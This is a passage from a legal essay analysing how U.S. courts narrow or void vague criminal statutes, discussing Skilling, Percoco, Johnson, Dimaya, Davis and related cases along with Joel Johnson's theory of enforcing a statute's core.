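Scalia (2010), in *Skilling v. United States*, agreed that the honest-services conviction could not stand, but thought the law was simply vague. Justices Clarence Thomas and Anthony Kennedy joined him on that point. He accepted that Congress had meant to bring back the earlier case law, but argued that a vague phrase doesn't become clearer by referring to decisions that are just as vague. He went through those decisions to show how little they agreed on.

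| Question | Some courts before *McNally* | Other courts before *McNally* |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the duty of honest service come from? | State or federal law | General principles, such as an employee's duty of loyalty |
| Must an employee have used the position for personal gain? | Yes | No |
| Must a private employer have suffered a loss? | Yes | No |
| What must an official do beyond breaching the duty? | Mislead or conceal | Cause actual harm to the state |

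One court had even said that the law condemned conduct lacking "moral uprightness" and "fundamental honesty, fair play and right dealing".

Scalia then objected that the majority had invented its core. None of the earlier decisions had limited honest-services fraud to bribes and kickbacks, and he knew of no later one that had. The Court's precedents allow it to save a statute only by a construction that is "fairly possible", and he thought some judge would have found this one in all those years if it were.

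The majority's evidence that bribery was the core showed only that the competing versions of the doctrine all covered bribery. Suppose one court punishes any breach of duty that brings private gain, and another punishes any breach that causes a loss. A bribe that costs the employer money is a crime in both courts, but neither has limited the crime to bribery. The two senses of "bank" in Nam's Bank Safety Act overlapped in the same way, but the word didn't mean the overlap. Scalia argued that Congress may have wanted to reach at least bribes and kickbacks, but it doesn't follow that the law covers only those.

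He also thought the narrowed law was still vague. Only someone who owes others a duty of honesty can deprive them of honest services, and the Court hadn't said who owes one. It might be public officials only, or private people who do business with the government, or every corporate officer.

Scalia argued that a court makes criminal law when it replaces a vague crime with a narrower one inside it, and that the Court had given up that power in 1812. He quoted a warning from an 1876 opinion against letting a legislature cast a net over everyone and leave the courts to decide whom to let out. He would have reversed Skilling's conviction because the law provided no standard. He doubted that courts should ever formally "strike down" a statute, though he acknowledged that his reasoning would defeat any later prosecution under this one.

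The majority replied that courts had rarely argued about the source or scope of the duty in bribery and kickback cases, because it was usually obvious that the defendant owed one. Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Skilling v. United States and Weyhrauch v. United States* notes that the Court thought potential defendants were well aware that bribery was illegal. This is a reasonable answer about notice for most defendants, but it doesn't explain how a law that covered at least bribes and kickbacks came to cover only those.

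Johnson replies that Scalia objected only to the source the Court used to find the rule's core, not to narrowing itself. In *Screws* the Court could point to the word "willfully" in the statute, but the statute in *Skilling* did not mention bribes, and the Court relied on earlier decisions that Congress had tried to revive. Johnson thinks courts may use such background material.

Part of Scalia's opinion fits this account, since he complained of judges who add to a statute "specific criteria that its text does not contain". But he also said that he knew of no precedent for "paring down" a vague standard to a narrower one within it. A court that limits "child" to victims of twelve and under is paring down the standard in this way, and it is also adding a criterion, "twelve", that isn't in the text. The disagreement is therefore more fundamental than Johnson allows.

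The comparison with severance gives Johnson a better answer. If narrowing a law means partly striking it down, the court can concede that Congress wanted to cover more than bribes and kickbacks, and hold only that the rest is too unclear to enforce. The usual test for severance is whether the legislature would have enacted what is left. A Congress that wanted to revive the whole doctrine would surely have preferred its central part to nothing. Unfortunately, the majority presented the result as a construction of Congress's words, which invited Scalia's reply.

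Severance is only a partial answer, though, because the justices could have chosen among several limits, including private gain, foreseeable harm and violation of state law, and each would have produced a different crime. They had much more freedom than a court choosing between eleven and thirteen. In *Skilling. More Blind Monks Examining the Elephant*, O'Sullivan reports discussing the decision with academics and practitioners, most of whom thought it sensible. O'Sullivan nevertheless agrees with Scalia that the Court was legislating.

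### *Percoco* and the duty that *Skilling* left undefined

Thirteen years later, in *Percoco v. United States* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court faced the question that Scalia had said it was leaving open. The defendant, Joseph Percoco, was a senior aide to Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. He resigned in April 2014 to run Cuomo's re-election campaign and went back to his old job that December. In between, a property developer's company paid him $35,000. A state agency had told the developer that he needed an agreement with local unions to get public money for a project. A few days before returning to office, Percoco called a senior official at the agency and urged that it drop the requirement, which it did the next day.

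This looks much like a bribe, but Percoco was a private citizen when he made the call. The trial judge told the jurors that Percoco still owed the public honest services if he "dominated and controlled" any government business and people in government relied on him because of a special relationship. The test came from *United States v. Margiotta* (1982), an appeals court decision about a local party chairman who held no elected office and used his influence to run a kickback scheme.

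All nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion held that the test was too vague, since it seemed to give the public a right to a private person's honest services once that person had enough clout. But he refused to hold that private citizens can never owe the duty, because someone outside government may, for example, agree to act as its agent. The government offered two narrower tests, one for people already selected for a government job and another for people who perform an official's functions with the government's acquiescence. The Court could not uphold the conviction on either test, because the jury had not received instructions on them.

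Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Thomas, would have gone further. SCOTUSblog quotes his view that "no set of instructions could have made things any better", because the whole idea of honest-services fraud is too uncertain, a problem he blamed on Congress rather than the Court.

*Percoco* supports Scalia's objection that the duty is undefined. The majority in *Skilling* had expected disputes about who owes honest services to be rare once the law was limited to bribes and kickbacks, yet *Margiotta* was itself a kickback case. But an official on the public payroll clearly owes the public honest services, and Gorsuch's view would let even that official escape the statute after taking a bribe. The *Percoco* majority had a less drastic remedy available, which was to narrow the law again, this time by limiting who can commit the crime.

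### Narrowing without saying so

In *Screws* and *Skilling*, the Court said that it was narrowing a statute because of vagueness. Johnson finds that the Court still narrows statutes but has since become reluctant to give vagueness as the reason. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), it threw out the bribery conviction of a former governor of Virginia, relying on dictionaries and precedent to limit "official act" to formal exercises of government power. It mentioned vagueness only afterwards, as a further reason.

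*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a law against exceeding one's "authorized access" to a computer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion limited the law to people who enter files or other areas of the computer that are off limits to them. She noted that a broader reading would make millions of ordinary users criminals, but she called this point "extra icing on a cake already frosted" and expressly declined to rely on constitutional avoidance.

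In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), a lower court had read the federal law on aggravated identity theft to cover anyone who recites another person's name while committing certain crimes. Four justices raised vagueness at oral argument, and Johnson filed a brief urging the Court to use vagueness avoidance openly. The Court narrowed the law to cases in which misuse of someone's identity is "at the crux" of the crime, but it relied on the law's text and title and said its concern about fair warning wasn't decisive. Gorsuch agreed only with the result and thought the law was vague and would remain so.

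Johnson suspects that the justices' views about interpretation explain this reticence. Barrett worries that a judge who bends a statute to serve some outside value is no longer carrying out the legislature's instructions. Justice Brett Kavanaugh distrusts rules that apply only when a judge declares a statute ambiguous, because judges disagree about what is ambiguous. Johnson answers Barrett that enforcing the core does carry out the legislature's instructions, as far as anyone can tell what they are. He replies to Kavanaugh that the exact line matters little, which is true of ages and speeds but wasn't true in *Skilling*.

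Johnson says that even if the Supreme Court keeps reaching narrow results, what it calls them matters to everyone below it. A judge can't tell from a ruling on the words "official act" how to read "uses", so lower courts keep reading criminal statutes literally and the Supreme Court keeps correcting them, which one appeals judge called "nearly an annual event". Prosecutors also defend broad readings by promising not to use them in unexpected ways.

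This is plausible, but *Percoco* suggests that openness may not help as much as Johnson hopes. *Skilling* narrowed the law very explicitly, yet the appeals court still upheld Percoco's conviction in 2021, reasoning that Congress had revived *Margiotta* along with the rest of the old case law. The better argument for openness is that it gives a losing defendant, or a legislature that wants the law to cover the lost cases again, a clear account of what the court removed and why.

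### A checklist for a legitimate narrowing

A judge who wants to narrow a vague penal statute, and not merely rewrite it, should be able to do the following:

1. Settle any ambiguity first, because each sense of a word such as "child" has a core of its own.
2. Ask whether the defendant's act lies in the core. If it does, hold that the statute covers the act and leave the outer limit for another case.
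3. Otherwise, keep only conduct that the legislature's words plainly covered before the court touched them.
4. Identify the source of the core, such as the statute's text, its title or a body of decisions that the legislature adopted. If the sources support more than one core, explain the choice, as Douglas did in *Screws*.
5. Check every element of the crime. A clear act is not enough if nobody can tell who is capable of committing it.
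6. Ask whether the legislature would have preferred the remaining part to no statute at all.
7. State the narrower crime in terms that a jury can apply, and don't uphold a conviction unless a jury has applied them.
8. Say openly what the court has cut away, and leave it to the legislature to put any of it back in clearer words.

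## Voiding a rule when no clear core can be found

In 1919 Congress made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for food and other necessities. Prosecutors used the law against the L. Cohen Grocery Company of St Louis for selling sugar at about twenty cents a pound. The grocer could not look up the highest lawful price, because Congress had neither set one nor said how to work one out. A reasonable price might have meant cost plus the usual margin, the price before the war, or whatever other grocers were charging that week.

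In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Supreme Court held the law void. Chief Justice Edward White wrote that it forbade "no specific or definite act", and compared it to a law against everything that a judge and jury considered unjust and harmful to the public. Joel Johnson, the law professor whose theory of narrowing the last section described, notes that White accepted a duty to save the statute if he could. But lower-court judges and officials had already tried painstakingly to find a standard in it, and White treated their failure as evidence that it contained none.

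A few clear violations, such as charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar, don't give a court a core it can enforce. Most of the crime stays the same wherever a court draws the line for "child". To narrow "unreasonable price", though, a court would first have had to choose whether to judge prices by cost, custom or competition, and each choice would make a different crime. A grocer who paid a high price for sugar and added a small margin would be innocent if the test were cost, and perhaps guilty if it were the pre-war price.

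Fifty years later, in *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), the Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a pavement and behave in a manner "annoying to persons passing by". It did so partly because the ordinance interfered with the right to assemble. Justice Potter Stewart distinguished an imprecise standard that people can still understand from a rule in which "no standard of conduct is specified at all". The Ohio courts had upheld the ordinance without settling whether the police officer, the jury or a reasonable person had to be annoyed.

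A law against driving at a "dangerous" speed is imprecise in an acceptable way, because two people who disagree about whether 60 miles an hour is dangerous are still estimating the same thing, the risk of a crash. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1913 that the law is full of cases in which a man's fate depends on estimating some matter of degree correctly. But two people can agree on every fact about a group of teenagers singing on a pavement and still disagree about whether the teenagers are annoying, without either of them having made a wrong estimate.

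### The fifteen-year sentence in *Johnson*

The Armed Career Criminal Act of 1984 was a harder case, because its wording looks like an ordinary matter of degree. Federal law bars convicted felons from having guns, and at the time a violation normally carried up to ten years in prison. The Act raises this to a minimum of fifteen years and a maximum of life for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" or a serious drug offence. A felony is violent if prosecutors must prove the use or threat of force to convict someone of it. Burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives also count, as does any felony that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical ..." to someone else. Lawyers call these last words the residual clause.

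In 2010 the FBI began watching Samuel Johnson, later the defendant in the Supreme Court case *Johnson v. United States* (2015), because of his part in a white-supremacist organisation. He told undercover agents that he had made explosives and planned to attack the Mexican consulate in Minnesota, and he showed them an AK-47 and more than a thousand rounds of ammunition. He pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon. The trial judge counted his earlier convictions for robbery, attempted robbery and possessing a short-barrelled shotgun as three violent felonies, and sentenced him to fifteen years in prison.

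The dispute was about the shotgun. Possessing one illegally doesn't require the use of force and isn't a listed crime, so it could count only under the residual clause. At first the lawyers argued only about whether it did. The justices then ordered a second hearing on whether the clause was too vague to enforce.

Under *Taylor v. United States* (1990), judges classified a defendant's earlier crime by its legal definition rather than by what the defendant had actually done. They did this because the Act refers to people with "convictions" and because a court can rarely reconstruct the facts behind an old guilty plea. To apply the residual clause, judges therefore had to imagine the ordinary case of the crime and estimate how dangerous it was.

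Justice Scalia, writing for six justices, found two uncertainties in this ordinary-case approach. The first was that judges had no reliable way to decide what the ordinary case looked like. A typical person who tampers with a witness might offer a bribe or make a threat. The clause also gave judges no basis for choosing between two accounts of attempted burglary. In 2007 the Court had reasoned that the crime was risky because a police officer or homeowner might confront an armed burglar. Scalia, dissenting, had thought it more likely that the occupant would shout "Who's there?" from a window and the burglar would run away.

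Judges also didn't know how much risk was enough. The word "otherwise" required them to compare a crime with the four listed ones, but the risk those crimes pose also varies. A burglar may enter an occupied home at night or an empty one by day, and an extortionist may threaten a beating or send a letter threatening to reveal a secret. Scalia had once compared the clause to a list of fire-engine red, light pink, maroon and navy blue, followed by colours that "otherwise involve shades of red".

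He accepted that each uncertainty might be tolerable alone, but the combination is worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that one judge pictures a burglar who runs away and puts the chance of injury at 2 per cent, while another pictures an armed burglar and puts it at 20 per cent. If the threshold were known to be 10 per cent, the judges would disagree only about the chance of injury, which better evidence might settle. If the threshold could lie anywhere from 1 to 30 per cent, either judge could reach either result without picturing a different burglar.

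It was also unclear whether a judge should count only the risk that the shotgun would go off by accident while its owner had it, or also the risk that the owner would later use it in a crime. Burglary and extortion are on the list even though any injury usually comes after the criminal act itself. So the clause had to cover some later harm, but it did not specify how much later.

### Four earlier attempts

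By 2015 the Court had applied the residual clause four times. In his dissent in the last of these cases, quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Scalia's Sykes Dissent*, Scalia joked that the justices tried to include a residual-clause case in about every second or third volume of their reports.

| Case | Crime | Covered? | Test | Why it didn't help with other crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *James* (2007) | Attempted burglary | Yes | Compare it with the closest listed crime, completed burglary | Most crimes have no close counterpart on the list |
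| *Begay* (2008) | Drunk driving | No | Ask whether the crime is typically "purposeful, violent, and aggressive" | Judges still had to imagine the typical crime, and "aggressive" was unclear |
| *Chambers* (2009) | Failing to report to prison | No | Consult a statistical report | Thousands of crimes have no such report |
| *Sykes* (2011) | Fleeing the police in a car | Yes | Use common sense, with statistics as support | The state law covered both high-speed chases and merely failing to stop at once |

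Lower courts also struggled, and Scalia was troubled that their judges disagreed about what they were supposed to be asking. He said that disagreement about whether a particular crime counted would have meant little, since clear laws also produce close cases. In conspiracy cases, some judges considered only the danger of agreeing to commit a crime, while others also considered the chance that the conspirators would carry it out. In statutory rape cases, some pictured an offender much older than the victim, while others allowed for couples close in age.

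These failures count as evidence because a court can't prove directly that a statute has no core. It can only look for one, and a long search by many judges who wanted to find one is about as good a test as the law has. In 2007 and 2011 the Court had rejected the suggestion that the clause was vague. Scalia observed that this kind of mistake shows up in later cases, when the law doesn't become as predictable as the Court had said it would.

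Justice Alito, in a dissent that FindLaw reprints, answered that resolving disagreements among lower courts is one of the Court's main jobs, and that it shouldn't strike down the laws that cause them. He added that the disagreements seemed worse to the Court than they were, because lawyers mostly ask it to review crimes on which lower courts have split. The Court had heard only three residual-clause cases since *James*, which was not a heavy burden. But the majority could quote Alito's own opinion in *Chambers*, where he had called the clause "nearly impossible to apply consistently".

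He made a better objection elsewhere in the dissent. The phrase "ordinary case" never appears in the Act. The justices had imposed the ordinary-case approach themselves, and all four attempts relied on it, so the failure of those attempts shows only that the clause doesn't work with that approach. SCOTUSblog's *The Court strikes down the ACCA's residual clause as vague* (2015) also questioned whether the approach was the real problem.

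### Clear cases under a void clause

The government argued that some crimes plainly carry a serious risk of injury, so the clause must have a core. Scalia replied that the risk was often unclear even in the government's examples. One was Connecticut's crime of rioting in a prison, which includes any organised disobedience to the prison's rules. The ordinary case might be a riot, a food fight in the cafeteria or a group of prisoners who refuse to move.

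Justice Scalia also relied on *Cohen Grocery*, which struck down a ban on unreasonable prices, and *Coates*, which struck down a ban on annoying passersby on the sidewalk. He noted that charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would surely be unreasonable, and that spitting in someone's face would surely be annoying. Since such clear examples hadn't saved those laws, he saw no reason why a few obviously risky crimes should save the residual clause.

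This is hard to reconcile with *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Court had refused five years earlier to let challengers rely on other people's doubtful cases. Alito understood the established rule to be that a law is void only if it is vague in all its applications. He thought the price and pavement laws met that condition because they contained no standard at all. Scalia called the condition a tautology, arguing that once judges decide a law is vague, they declare it vague in every application, whether or not it is.

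Alito was right that the majority had loosened the rule, and the opinion doesn't explain why *Humanitarian Law Project* is still good law under the looser version, but the two decisions can be reconciled. A judge can tell that teaching someone to resolve disputes is "training" without knowing where training ends, because the word describes what to look for. Under the residual clause, a judge couldn't call any crime clearly risky without first imagining its ordinary case, which nobody knew how to do.

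Alito also warned that the decision could have far-reaching effects, because many other laws use similar words. The government had listed them in a 99-page appendix. Scalia answered that under almost all of those laws, a jury judges the risk of what a particular defendant did on a particular day. He did not object to applying the phrase "substantial risk" to real events.

### What the other justices would have done

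Eight justices agreed that the fifteen-year sentence could not stand, but only six thought that the clause was void.

| Justices | Is the residual clause valid? | Does possessing the shotgun count? | Does the sentence stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalia, with Roberts, Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan | No | No need to decide | No |
| Kennedy and Thomas | Yes | No | No |
| Alito | Yes | Yes | Yes |

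Thomas, whose reasoning on this point Kennedy adopted, thought ordinary interpretation settled the case. People can keep a short-barrelled shotgun locked up, unloaded or in pieces. In reported cases, police found one in a gun cabinet in an empty house, another in the boot of a car, and a third with no firing pin. Thomas concluded that the risk was too remote to count, because such a gun threatens nobody until its owner does something else with it, and that further act isn't part of the crime.

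Thomas's solution would have decided only the case in front of the Court, which is usually good practice with an unclear statute. But it would also have been the fifth attempt to supply a test, and there's little reason to think it would have worked better than the other four. Someone who breaks into a house hasn't injured anybody either, and must also decide to do something else before anybody gets hurt. Thomas said that burglary differs because it often invites a confrontation, but judges would have had to imagine the ordinary case of burglary to know how often that happens.

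Alito wanted to drop the ordinary-case approach for the residual clause and ask what the defendant had actually done. He noted that Congress used the word "element" in one part of the definition and "conduct" in the next, which suggests that "conduct" means actual events. He also thought the change might be fairer to defendants. Suppose one crime causes injury in 10 per cent of cases and another in 90 per cent. Under the ordinary-case approach, an offender who endangered nobody while committing the second crime faces the higher sentence, while a dangerous offender who committed the first may escape it. Samuel Johnson would probably have faced the higher sentence under Alito's approach, since he had the shotgun with him while selling drugs in a public car park.

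The majority declined to adopt this reading because the government hadn't asked for it, and because the reasons given in *Taylor* applied to the residual clause too. Alito replied that no rule limits judges to the saving interpretations that a party proposes, which seems right. The majority's second reason is stronger, because a sentencing judge would have to hold something like a second trial about a crime that might be decades old, often with no record beyond a guilty plea. Alito responded that the prosecution would bear the burden of proof, so missing records would help the defendant.

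### *Sessions v. Dimaya*

The Court extended *Johnson* to immigration law in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018). James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident from the Philippines, had two California convictions for first-degree burglary. The government tried to deport him for committing a "crime of violence". The law defined that term to include any felony that by its nature involves a substantial risk that the offender will use physical force against a person or property while committing it.

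Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a majority of five, found the same two faults as in *Johnson*. Judges had to imagine the ordinary case of a crime and decide whether its risk passed an undefined threshold. The government pointed out that this definition, unlike the residual clause, had no confusing list of examples. Kagan replied that the list had failed to cure the residual clause's vagueness but hadn't caused it.

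The government also argued that courts should tolerate more vagueness in deportation law because deportation is a civil matter. Justice Kagan and three other justices answered that deportation is severe enough to call for the criminal standard. Justice Gorsuch, who supplied the fifth vote, saw no reason to tolerate more vagueness in civil laws in general, since a civil penalty such as losing a home or a professional licence can be worse than many criminal sentences.

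Gorsuch based his concurrence mainly on the separation of powers, as he later did in *Davis*. He added that voters can't hold prosecutors and judges responsible for such decisions the way they can legislators. He noted that California's burglary law covers both armed intruders and door-to-door salesmen who enter a home to sell something dishonestly, and said nobody could say what the ordinary case was. He left open whether the statute required the ordinary-case approach, because the parties had assumed it did.

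Chief Justice Roberts, who had joined the majority in *Johnson*, dissented with Kennedy, Thomas and Alito. He thought the differences in wording mattered because this definition concerned force used by the offender during the crime, so judges didn't have to speculate about who else might get hurt afterwards. In 2004 a unanimous Court had called burglary the classic example of a crime the definition covered.

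This argument answers part of *Johnson*. It would have settled the shotgun puzzle, because merely possessing a gun involves no force. But a judge applying it still wouldn't know whether to picture the intruder or the salesman. Thomas offered a more complete solution in his own dissent. He would have judges look at the defendant's actual conduct, and Kennedy and Alito joined him on that point. Thomas also doubted that courts should void vague laws at all, particularly deportation laws.

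### Whether the vagueness doctrine has a historical basis

Thomas had set out this doubt at length in *Johnson*. He argued that before the late nineteenth century, courts read vague penal laws strictly instead of declaring them unconstitutional. His best-known example is an English law that imposed death for stealing "sheep, or other cattle". "Cattle" then covered most farm animals, but the judges thought the general words too loose to create a capital crime and applied the law only to sheep.

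Early American judges did much the same. In 1815 prosecutors charged several sailors under a federal law that made it a capital crime to "make a revolt" on a ship. Justice Bushrod Washington found so many definitions of the phrase that he refused to recommend a guilty verdict, however strong the evidence. But he didn't hold the law void, and in 1826 he wrote a Supreme Court opinion defining a closely related offence in the same law.

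According to Thomas, the modern vagueness doctrine began when railways and other companies challenged laws against unreasonable rates, and the Supreme Court first used it to void a law in 1914. He thought it developed alongside substantive due process, the practice of striking down laws that interfere with rights the Constitution doesn't list. The Court used both doctrines against economic regulation in the early twentieth century and later against restrictions on abortion. Thomas suspected that judges were using an indefinite idea to defeat laws they disliked. He also said that "due process of law" may originally have required only that the government follow existing law.

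Gorsuch replied in *Dimaya* that the doctrine, properly understood, expresses old principles of due process and the separation of powers. Thomas had read the case about sheep as judges interpreting a statute, but Gorsuch thought the judges had treated the words "other cattle" as having no legal effect because they gave no fair warning. Parliament then passed a new law that named bulls, cows, oxen and several other animals.

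Thomas is probably right that early judges did not think of themselves as striking laws down, but his examples support his conclusion less well. The judges who spared thieves of "other cattle" kept the named animal and refused to enforce the open-ended phrase after it. The *Johnson* majority did almost exactly the same when it kept burglary, arson, extortion and explosives and refused to enforce the words that followed. The 1826 decision took the alternative approach, in which the judges themselves defined a crime that Congress had left undefined. Anyone who worries about judges doing the legislature's work should find that more troubling than a refusal to enforce.

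### Three conditions under which narrowing fails

Joel Johnson accepts that judges can't narrow every vague law in the way he recommends. He gives three conditions under which they can't, and thinks at least one of them explains each case in which the Supreme Court has voided a law for vagueness.

The first case is a word with no scale, where no instance is clearer than another. Joel Johnson imagines an ordinance that says "no games in the park". A court can't keep the clearest games and drop the doubtful ones, because chess is as clearly a game as football is. It would have to decide which games to ban, which was the city's job. But if the ordinance dealt with broken windows and injured passers-by, a court could reasonably limit it to ball games. Long Beach, California, has a similar rule, which forbids people to play "any game" in its parks and on its beaches outside the places set aside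 for games.

A law can also depend on a value judgment that people dispute too deeply for a court to settle. His example is a statute against "doing morally bad things". Nearly everyone would agree that it covers murder, but a court that kept only the agreed cases would need its own theory of morality to list them. He places *Cohen Grocery* in this category, and suggests that repeated failures to construe a law are a sign of this problem.

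Whether a rule has a clear core doesn't predict very well whether courts will void it. Federal law allows the government to deport noncitizens for "crimes involving moral turpitude", a phrase one appeals judge has called meaningless, but the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to an earlier version of that law in 1951. Courts also enforce many laws that contain the word "unreasonable". In *Cohen Grocery*, White distinguished some of these laws because their text or subject supplied a standard, so perhaps it is more useful to ask whether judges have anything to consult besides their own views.

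Finally, something may prevent a court from adopting a narrower reading that would otherwise be available. State courts have the last word on what state laws mean, so if a state court has read a vague law broadly, a federal court must accept that reading and decide whether the result is constitutional. This limit explains most of the cases in which the Supreme Court has voided a law for vagueness. Apart from the price-control cases of the 1920s and the decisions that began with *Johnson*, all of them involved state laws that state courts had already construed. In *Coates*, for example, the justices could not read "annoying" as "obstructing the pavement" after the Ohio courts had declined to.

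Joel Johnson thinks all three conditions were present in *Johnson*. The ordinary-case approach limited how the Court could read the clause, the two uncertainties meant the clause didn't fit the usual pattern of core and penumbra, and the four failed attempts suggested a deeper dispute. The last two claims seem a little forced, because "risk" has a scale, unlike "game", and a risk of injury is more a question of fact than of values. The first claim is the most important, but the comparison with state courts is imperfect. A federal court cannot overrule Ohio's reading of an Ohio law, whereas the justices could have overruled their own decision in *Taylor* and chose not to.

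### *United States v. Hemani*

In 2026 the Supreme Court had a chance to decide whether a vague phrase in another federal gun law has a core. The law makes it a crime for an "unlawful user" of a controlled substance to possess a gun, punishable by up to fifteen years in prison, but Congress never defined "unlawful user." Ali Hemani had a gun at home and told federal agents that he used marijuana about every other day.

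In *Brief of Professor Joel S. Johnson as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondent*, Johnson (2026) told the Court that the phrase could cover anyone from a person who had once tried a drug to a person holding a gun while high. A long-standing federal regulation treats a single use in the past year as enough, and about one in four Americans aged twelve and over had used a drug illegally in that time. The government's lawyers proposed limiting the phrase to habitual users, but didn't say how much use makes a habit or when a habit ends. Johnson urged the justices to limit the phrase to its core, which he took to be people who are impaired while armed. The Drug Policy Alliance (2026), a group that campaigns for drug-law reform, argued instead that the statute was void for vagueness.

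The Supreme Court took neither route in *United States v. Hemani* (2026). Gorsuch accepted, for the sake of argument, the government's account of whom the law covers, and held that prosecuting Hemani on that basis violated the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms. The government had compared the law to early American laws about habitual drunkards, but he found that those laws concerned people too drunk to manage their own affairs, not people who merely drank often. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026) summarises three separate concurrences, none of which was based on vagueness either.

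The decision leaves the meaning of "unlawful user" unsettled. Gorsuch said the Court was not ruling on bans for people who are presently intoxicated, or on prosecutions with proof that a particular defendant's drug use makes him dangerous. Joel Johnson identified people who are intoxicated while armed as the core, so prosecutors may end up close to his reading without any court adopting it. But a person who uses a drug once a month still can't tell from the statute whether owning a gun is a crime.

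## What may not be done to save a vague rule, and what voiding leaves behind

Maurice Davis and Andre Glover robbed several petrol stations in Texas, usually in the early morning and with their faces covered. One man pointed a short-barrelled shotgun at an employee while another took cigarettes and demanded money. The robberies ended with a high-speed car chase on wet roads and a crash.

A jury convicted both men of robbery and of conspiracy to commit robbery. These convictions, together with one against Davis for possessing a gun as a felon, allowed sentences of up to 70 years for Davis and 100 for Glover. Prosecutors had also charged each man twice, once based on robbery and once on the conspiracy, under a federal law that adds a mandatory sentence for using a gun in a "crime of violence". Because of the shotgun, a first violation carried at least ten years and a second at least twenty-five,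 so the judge had to add 35 years to each man's other sentences. Glover's total came to more than 41 years and Davis's to more than 50.

The law defines a crime of violence in two ways. Under its elements clause, a felony counts if prosecutors must prove the use, attempted use or threat of force, as they must for robbery. Under its residual clause, a felony counts if "by its nature" it involves a substantial risk of force in the course of the crime. The conspiracy charge depended on the residual clause, because people can agree to rob a shop without using or threatening force.

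Judges had long applied this clause by imagining the ordinary case of a crime, and its wording was nearly identical to that of the deportation law in *Dimaya*. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Davis* (2019), the government conceded that the clause was void if judges had to apply it that way. The government instead asked the Court to let a jury decide whether the defendant's actual conduct had created a substantial risk of force.

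### Why the majority refused the new reading

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for five justices, rejected the government's reading because he didn't think Congress had written the law that way. He granted that it would cure the vagueness. It would also avoid the trouble with old records that had worried the Court in *Johnson*, because the jury in a gun case already hears about the underlying crime.

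The word "offense" appears only once in the definition. Everyone agreed that in the elements clause it means a type of crime, such as robbery in general, but the government needed it to mean one person's conduct in the residual clause. Gorsuch also thought "by its nature" was a strange way to describe what happened on one occasion. A Justice Department regulation on early release referred to offenses that are dangerous "by its nature or conduct", which suggests that the government itself saw a difference between the two.

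Congress had copied the definition in 1986 from a general one it enacted two years earlier. In 2004 a unanimous Court had read the general definition as referring to types of crime. Dozens of other federal laws use one definition or the other, apparently at random. Under the government's reading, if somebody supplied explosives for a crime of violence, a jury would consider the actual conduct, but if somebody supplied only information about explosives, a judge would have to imagine the ordinary case of the crime.

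The government also argued that, even if its reading wasn't the best one, constitutional avoidance required the Court to adopt any "fairly possible" reading that would save the law. Gorsuch doubted this. The Court had sometimes saved a criminal law by choosing a narrower reading, as in *Skilling*, but nobody had shown him a case in which it had used avoidance to make a criminal law reach more people. Under the government's reading, the law would reach more people, because it would cover those who commit a usually peaceful crime in a violent way.

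In 1968 Congress punished the use of a gun in any federal felony, and in 1984 it limited the law to crimes of violence. Gorsuch thought the government's new reading would largely undo that limit, since most felonies become risky when the offender brings a gun. The government answered that selling counterfeit handbags while armed would not count as a crime of violence. Gorsuch asked how jurors were supposed to know that, when the seller knew the risks of the trade and chose to carry a gun.

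Lenity supported Gorsuch's refusal because lenity and the vagueness doctrine rest on the same grounds. A court that broadens an unclear law to save it punishes people whom the law didn't clearly warn, which is the problem it was trying to fix. Gorsuch wrote that using avoidance in this way would put it "at war" with lenity.

In this part of the opinion, the Court clearly stated what a court may not do to save a vague rule. It didn't strictly need to, because it had already decided that the words couldn't support the government's reading. The argument from notice is strongest for people who had already acted. After a published decision, an armed handbag seller would have had some warning, but the objection that judges had written the crime would remain.

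### Kavanaugh's dissent

Justice Brett Kavanaugh (2019), dissenting in *United States v. Davis*, thought the majority had misread an ordinary law and then struck it down because of that misreading. Criminal laws often refer to a "substantial risk". In New York, for example, a person commits reckless endangerment by recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious injury to someone else. Jurors apply such laws regularly, and the Court had said in *Johnson* that it didn't doubt their validity.

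Kavanaugh argued that the ordinary-case approach belongs to laws about past convictions. The Court had adopted it there partly to avoid a second trial about an old crime, and partly because the Sixth Amendment generally requires a jury, not a judge, to find facts that raise the maximum sentence. Neither reason applied to Davis and Glover, whose jury had heard the evidence about the robberies. He quoted an appeals judge who supposed that an ordinary person would want to know what happened before saying whether a crime had posed a risk of violence.

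He also responded to the textual arguments. In 2009 the Court had interpreted a definition of domestic violence in which the single word "offense" referred both to the legal elements of a crime and to the relationship between a particular offender and victim. He thought the phrase "in the course of committing the offense" described something a real person did. The law also lacked the word "conviction", which had helped lead the Court to the ordinary-case approach elsewhere.

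Kavanaugh thought avoidance settled the case even if the text was doubtful. In his view, a court must use avoidance, among other tools, before it turns to lenity, and once avoidance produces a reasonable reading that keeps the law valid, no serious ambiguity remains for lenity to resolve.

He also did not accept that the government's reading was broader. Each reading covers some crimes that the other leaves out, as the table shows for crimes without force as an element.

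| Type of crime | How the defendant committed it | Covered under the ordinary-case reading? | Covered under the actual-conduct reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually risky | Violently | Yes | Yes |
| Usually risky | Peacefully | Yes | No |
| Usually peaceful | Violently | No | Yes |
| Usually peaceful | Peacefully | No | No |

Gorsuch conceded in a footnote that the government's reading would help some defendants. The two readings overlap, but each covers some cases the other doesn't, like the two senses of "bank" in Nam's Bank Safety Act. A court could punish only people who broke that Act on both readings, but the same solution would fail here, because a judge would still have to imagine a crime's ordinary case to decide whether it counted on both.

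Kavanaugh was therefore right that neither reading is simply narrower, but this doesn't defeat the majority's argument. Someone who commits a usually peaceful crime violently would face a new mandatory sentence, and a court can't justify that sentence by sparing someone else from one.

### Where the two sides part

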